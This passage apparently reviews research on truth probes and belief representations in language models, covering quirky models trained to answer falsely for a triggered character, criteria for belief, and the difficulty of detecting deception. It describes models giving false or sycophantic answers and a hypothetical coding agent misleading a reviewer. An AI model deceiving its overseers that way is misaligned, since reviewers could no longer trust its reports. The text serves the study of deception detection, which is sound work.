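| Difference of averages | 69% |
| Contrast-consistent search, trained on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search, trained on all questions | 15% |

Contrast-consistent search got much worse when trained on questions that people can't answer, although it needs no labels and so should have benefited. Varying the wording of the prompts also reduced its share in Mistral 7B from 67% to about zero, while the share for logistic regression on both answers fell only from 87% to 83%.

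Probes on middle layers mostly kept giving the correct answer for Bob, but those on later layers sometimes switched to the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as the best probe. An experimenter can apply this rule without knowing when the model is wrong.

They also tried to detect Bob's prompts without any examples of them. They recorded every layer's probe output on Alice's easy questions, and flagged any prompt that produced an unusual combination of outputs. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The detector could have reacted to Bob's name alone, but it did worst on the three sets where the models had hardly learned to answer differently for Bob, which suggests it mostly reacted to how the model processed the question.

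These results are strong evidence against the idea that truth probes only detect what a model is about to output. The models still contained information about the correct answer while giving another, and a probe trained on cases where the output was reliable could usually find it. The probes also didn't follow the opinion of the character in the prompt, whereas many contrast-consistent probes did in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues.

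It is less clear whether the models were saying anything false. Several prompts ask what the character thinks, as in "Does Bob think that Cape Town is in the Northern hemisphere?", so answering yes correctly reports Bob's opinion. The fine-tuning also taught each model to give correct answers for Alice in exactly the format of the test, which may have made the correct answer easier to find than it would be in an ordinary assistant.

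The design doesn't rule out a human simulator either. Alice's answers are true, but a competent judge with an answer key would also give them, so a probe for that judge's conclusion would score as well as a probe for truth. Bob's rules mostly don't resemble the mistakes of real judges. One exception is a set of questions about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, where Bob answers "contradict" whenever the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never". Crowdworkers left that pattern in a well-known dataset. A more direct test would have Bob make the recorded mistakes of the people who rate a model, and train the probe only on questions those people got right.

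Later researchers have extended the approach. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data, but they could recover it either by questioning the model or by examining its activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report the model's latent knowledge, instead of training a separate probe. *MechELK* (2026) tests its method on quirky models and on TruthfulQA, and also measures how often the method reports hidden knowledge where there is none.

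### Four conditions for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that a representation inside a model should meet to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | Requirement | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model ought to know the answer | Compare a probe's verdicts with settled facts |
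| Coherence | It obeys logic and doesn't depend on wording | Check that "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" get the same value |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works for every subject | Train a probe on statements about cities and test it on statements about numbers |
| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to write | Make "Umbrellas help keep people dry" look false inside the model, and see whether it still recommends an umbrella for the rain |

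Coherence also covers combinations of statements. If a probe gives 90% to "Paris is in France" and 80% to "Proust was a French author", it must give between 70% and 80% to both being true. These tests don't need an answer key. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities for even and odd should add up to 100%.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither accuracy nor coherence alone is enough to identify a belief, citing the earlier failures of probes trained on labels and of contrast-consistent search. Uniformity across subjects matters because it would let researchers read a model's beliefs where they don't know the answers themselves. Use is the hardest criterion to test, because predicting what a model will do with a belief requires knowing what else affects its output. A model that informs people and one that deceives them would both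 benefit from accurate beliefs but would write different things.

A prediction of the judge's conclusion could meet all four conditions. It is accurate on settled questions, coherent if the judge is, and covers every subject on which the judge has a view. Tuning on approval would also reward a model for using it. The use test could still distinguish this prediction from truth if success depended on the facts rather than on the judge's opinion. For example, if the task is to write a program that runs correctly and the judge wrongly thinks a function works, a model that relies on the judge's view will call the function and the program will fail.

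Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions. They trained linear probes on the activations that pass from layer to layer and on the outputs of single attention heads. They report the following results:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Large models separated true from false statements strongly |
| Coherence | Moderate in all the models |
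| Uniformity | Truth directions were consistent across subjects when the training data were diverse |
| Use | Moving activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did |

The results were most encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts, such as a minimal form of functionalism, which defines a mental state by the role it plays.

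The results for accuracy and use are the strongest, but neither is decisive. Even if steering a model along a direction changes its behaviour, the model may not use that direction as a belief. When Ying and colleagues steered a model along their most general truth direction, it became less likely to answer factual questions correctly. Uniformity also depended on diverse training data, so it may not extend to subjects unlike those in the data, where researchers would most like to rely on a probe.

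*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) points out that a model's internal states could predict whether claims are true without being belief-like. They might, for example, be desires whose strength happens to correlate with truth. This is a practical concern after preference tuning, because a tuned model could represent how desirable a statement is as a reply. Raters usually prefer true statements, so researchers using a probe could mistake that representation for a belief.

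### Moving a premise along the truth direction

If a model uses a truth direction when it reasons, making a premise look false should also affect the conclusion. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested this with school science questions. In one example, the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there, and the conclusion is that New York's shortest period of daylight occurs in December.

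The researchers gave Llama 2 13B premises marked as correct, followed by a conclusion. Without changing the text, they moved the activations at the end of each premise towards the "false" side of a truth direction in seven of the model's layers. They then measured where the conclusion fell along the same direction. Conclusions that followed from the premises became less probable, by at most about ten percentage points, and conclusions that contradicted the premises became more probable. The direction found by logistic regression had less effect than the one found by taking the difference of averages.

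This is evidence that the direction is part of how the model draws conclusions and not just a by-product. But the effect was modest, and the experiment measured the conclusion with the direction itself, not with the model's written answer. The directions also responded to irrelevant text. When the researchers trained probes for Llama 2 7B on statements without premises, an unrelated or scrambled premise changed the conclusion's probability about as much, on average, as a relevant one. When they trained the probes with premises present, the irrelevant text still had 41% to 79% of the effect of a relevant premise.

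The later layers of the instruction-tuned OLMo 7B responded much more than those of the base version to whether the text called a premise correct or incorrect. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent as true what it has been told, even when that conflicts with its own evaluation. This could help explain why truth probes did poorly on sycophantic answers.

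Schouten and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to separate a model's beliefs from commonly held ones. Their causal evidence doesn't help separate them. A person who comes to doubt a premise will also doubt what follows from it, so a model simulating that person would show the same effect.

### Beliefs, goals and actions

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) question whether experimenters can tell what a language model believes. They attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. Such predictions involve beliefs, desires and actions, and we can often infer one from the other two. For example, we know that a hungry dog wants food, so when it runs to the kitchen, we can infer that it believes there is food there.

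We know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. Suppose an assistant in an online shop tells a customer that a microwave has a quick-start button. The assistant may believe this and aim to inform the customer, or believe the opposite and aim to please. Both would produce the same reply, so an experimenter has to infer the belief and the goal together, and more than one combination may fit.

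Conversation also provides few actions to check a stated belief against. If someone predicts that a share price will rise and then sells all their shares, the sale is better evidence of what they believe than the prediction is. If a model says one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another, the experimenter has only two statements, and it isn't obvious which expresses the model's belief.

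Smith and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from the MASK benchmark, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a secret service agent and assures the president that a facility is secure, although the prompt mentions a breach. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction. The reply describes the agent's posture and tone of voice, as a story would. When the researchers told the model to stop roleplaying, it almost always dropped its assigned role.

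Smith and colleagues found the opposite when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept to this identity under normal questioning, and they think the prompt had changed what it believed. When a model's answers in two contexts contradict each other, the cause can therefore be a lie, a performance or a change of belief. They raise a similar doubt about models trained to give wrong answers after a trigger, which would include the quirky models. Such a model may "know" that its answer is false, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

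Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier answered the stronger claim that language models can't have beliefs because their training only teaches them to predict text. They argued that a training objective doesn't determine how a system achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things because it helps them survive and reproduce. Predicting text might reward tracking the truth in the same way. Whether a particular model does so is largely an empirical question. They agree that behaviour provides limited evidence, and in their later work with the four conditions they look inside the model, where researchers can read and change every activation.

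Friedman and Duede (2026) draw the opposite lesson in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They argue that methods for reading beliefs from a model's internals are too fragile and that researchers should ground them in behaviour. Results with probes partly support this, since a direction's meaning can depend on the layer, the training data and the surrounding text. But behaviour in conversation doesn't establish what goal the model is pursuing, so neither kind of evidence seems sufficient alone.

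The reply that belief is an empirical question succeeds against the claim that models can't have beliefs, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty that Smith and colleagues describe. They also treat belief as something to establish by experiment, but they worry that the results of current experiments may fit several answers.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, propose a test that makes no assumption about which outcomes the model prefers. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, then among patients with the same stated probability, the decisions should be unrelated to which patients have the disease.

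Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. Its stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But if it diagnoses the disease in 24 of the 30 patients who are ill and only 7 of the 70 who are healthy, its decisions must reflect information that the 30% leaves out. No rational agent that believed the probability was 30% for every patient would decide this way, whatever its preferences. The test can only rule out stated probabilities as the model's beliefs, not confirm them, because a model that stated random probabilities and made random decisions would also pass.

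The same method could help distinguish truth from approval. An experimenter could tell the model, in both conversations, what a supervising doctor thinks. Suppose the model's decisions still followed the doctor's view among patients with the same stated probability. Either that view changed an estimate the model didn't report, or the doctor's approval affected the decisions directly. The experimenter might separate these explanations by varying whether the doctor would see the decision.

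Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act as software agents, whose actions can contradict what they say. Levinstein and Herrmann described a model's behaviour as confined to generating text, but language models now often run programs and carry out long tasks, which makes such studies easier. Suppose a coding agent tells a reviewer that a function works, but then avoids calling it because of a bug the reviewer could not have noticed. A model that relied only on predicting the reviewer's opinion would have called the function. The agent might still have avoided it out of habit, so the experimenter should run the task with and without the bug, keeping everything the reviewer can see the same. If the agent avoids the function only when the bug is there, its actions depend on a fact that the reviewer's opinion doesn't reflect.
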